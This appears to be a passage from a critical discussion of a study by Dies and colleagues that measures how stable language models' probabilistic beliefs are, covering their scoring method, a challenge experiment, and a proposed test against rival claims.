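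The low scores are hard to interpret because Dies and colleagues count "Given x, P" as neither true nor false when x is false. Suppose a model gives P a probability of .8 and x a probability of .7, treats them as independent, and gives "neither" no probability for either one. The conditional probability of P given x is still .8, but the probability that the whole sentence is true is .7 × .8, or .56. If the threshold is .6, P counts as unstable, but only because the model is unsure about x. They chose this measure deliberately, but they also tried one that corrects for doubt about x, and its scores were much closer to 1. The two measures ranked beliefs similarly, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores.

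A separate experiment tested whether the scores predict behaviour. The researchers paired beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability. This is the right kind of test because it separates stability from strength. They asked each model whether the statements were true, then challenged its answer three times, as a doubtful user might. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability of the model's original answer moved more for the less stable beliefs. But the differences were small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. The measure also counted increases in support as movement, so it didn't distinguish beliefs that strengthened under challenge from those that weakened.

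The evidence therefore suggests that some of the models' high probabilities are more stable than others, but it doesn't show that many would meet Leitgeb's standard. Meeting that standard also wouldn't make a belief trustworthy, because a mistaken belief can be stable enough to survive all correction.

An example from Dies and colleagues suggests a more revealing test, which would score a belief only against relevant rivals. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France", yet also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Most of the statements in their experiment don't compete in this way. Learning where Surat is, for example, shouldn't change an opinion about where Oslo is. The narrower score would show whether a belief is vulnerable to a competing claim the model treats as plausible, or whether the probe's reading changes whenever another sentence comes first.
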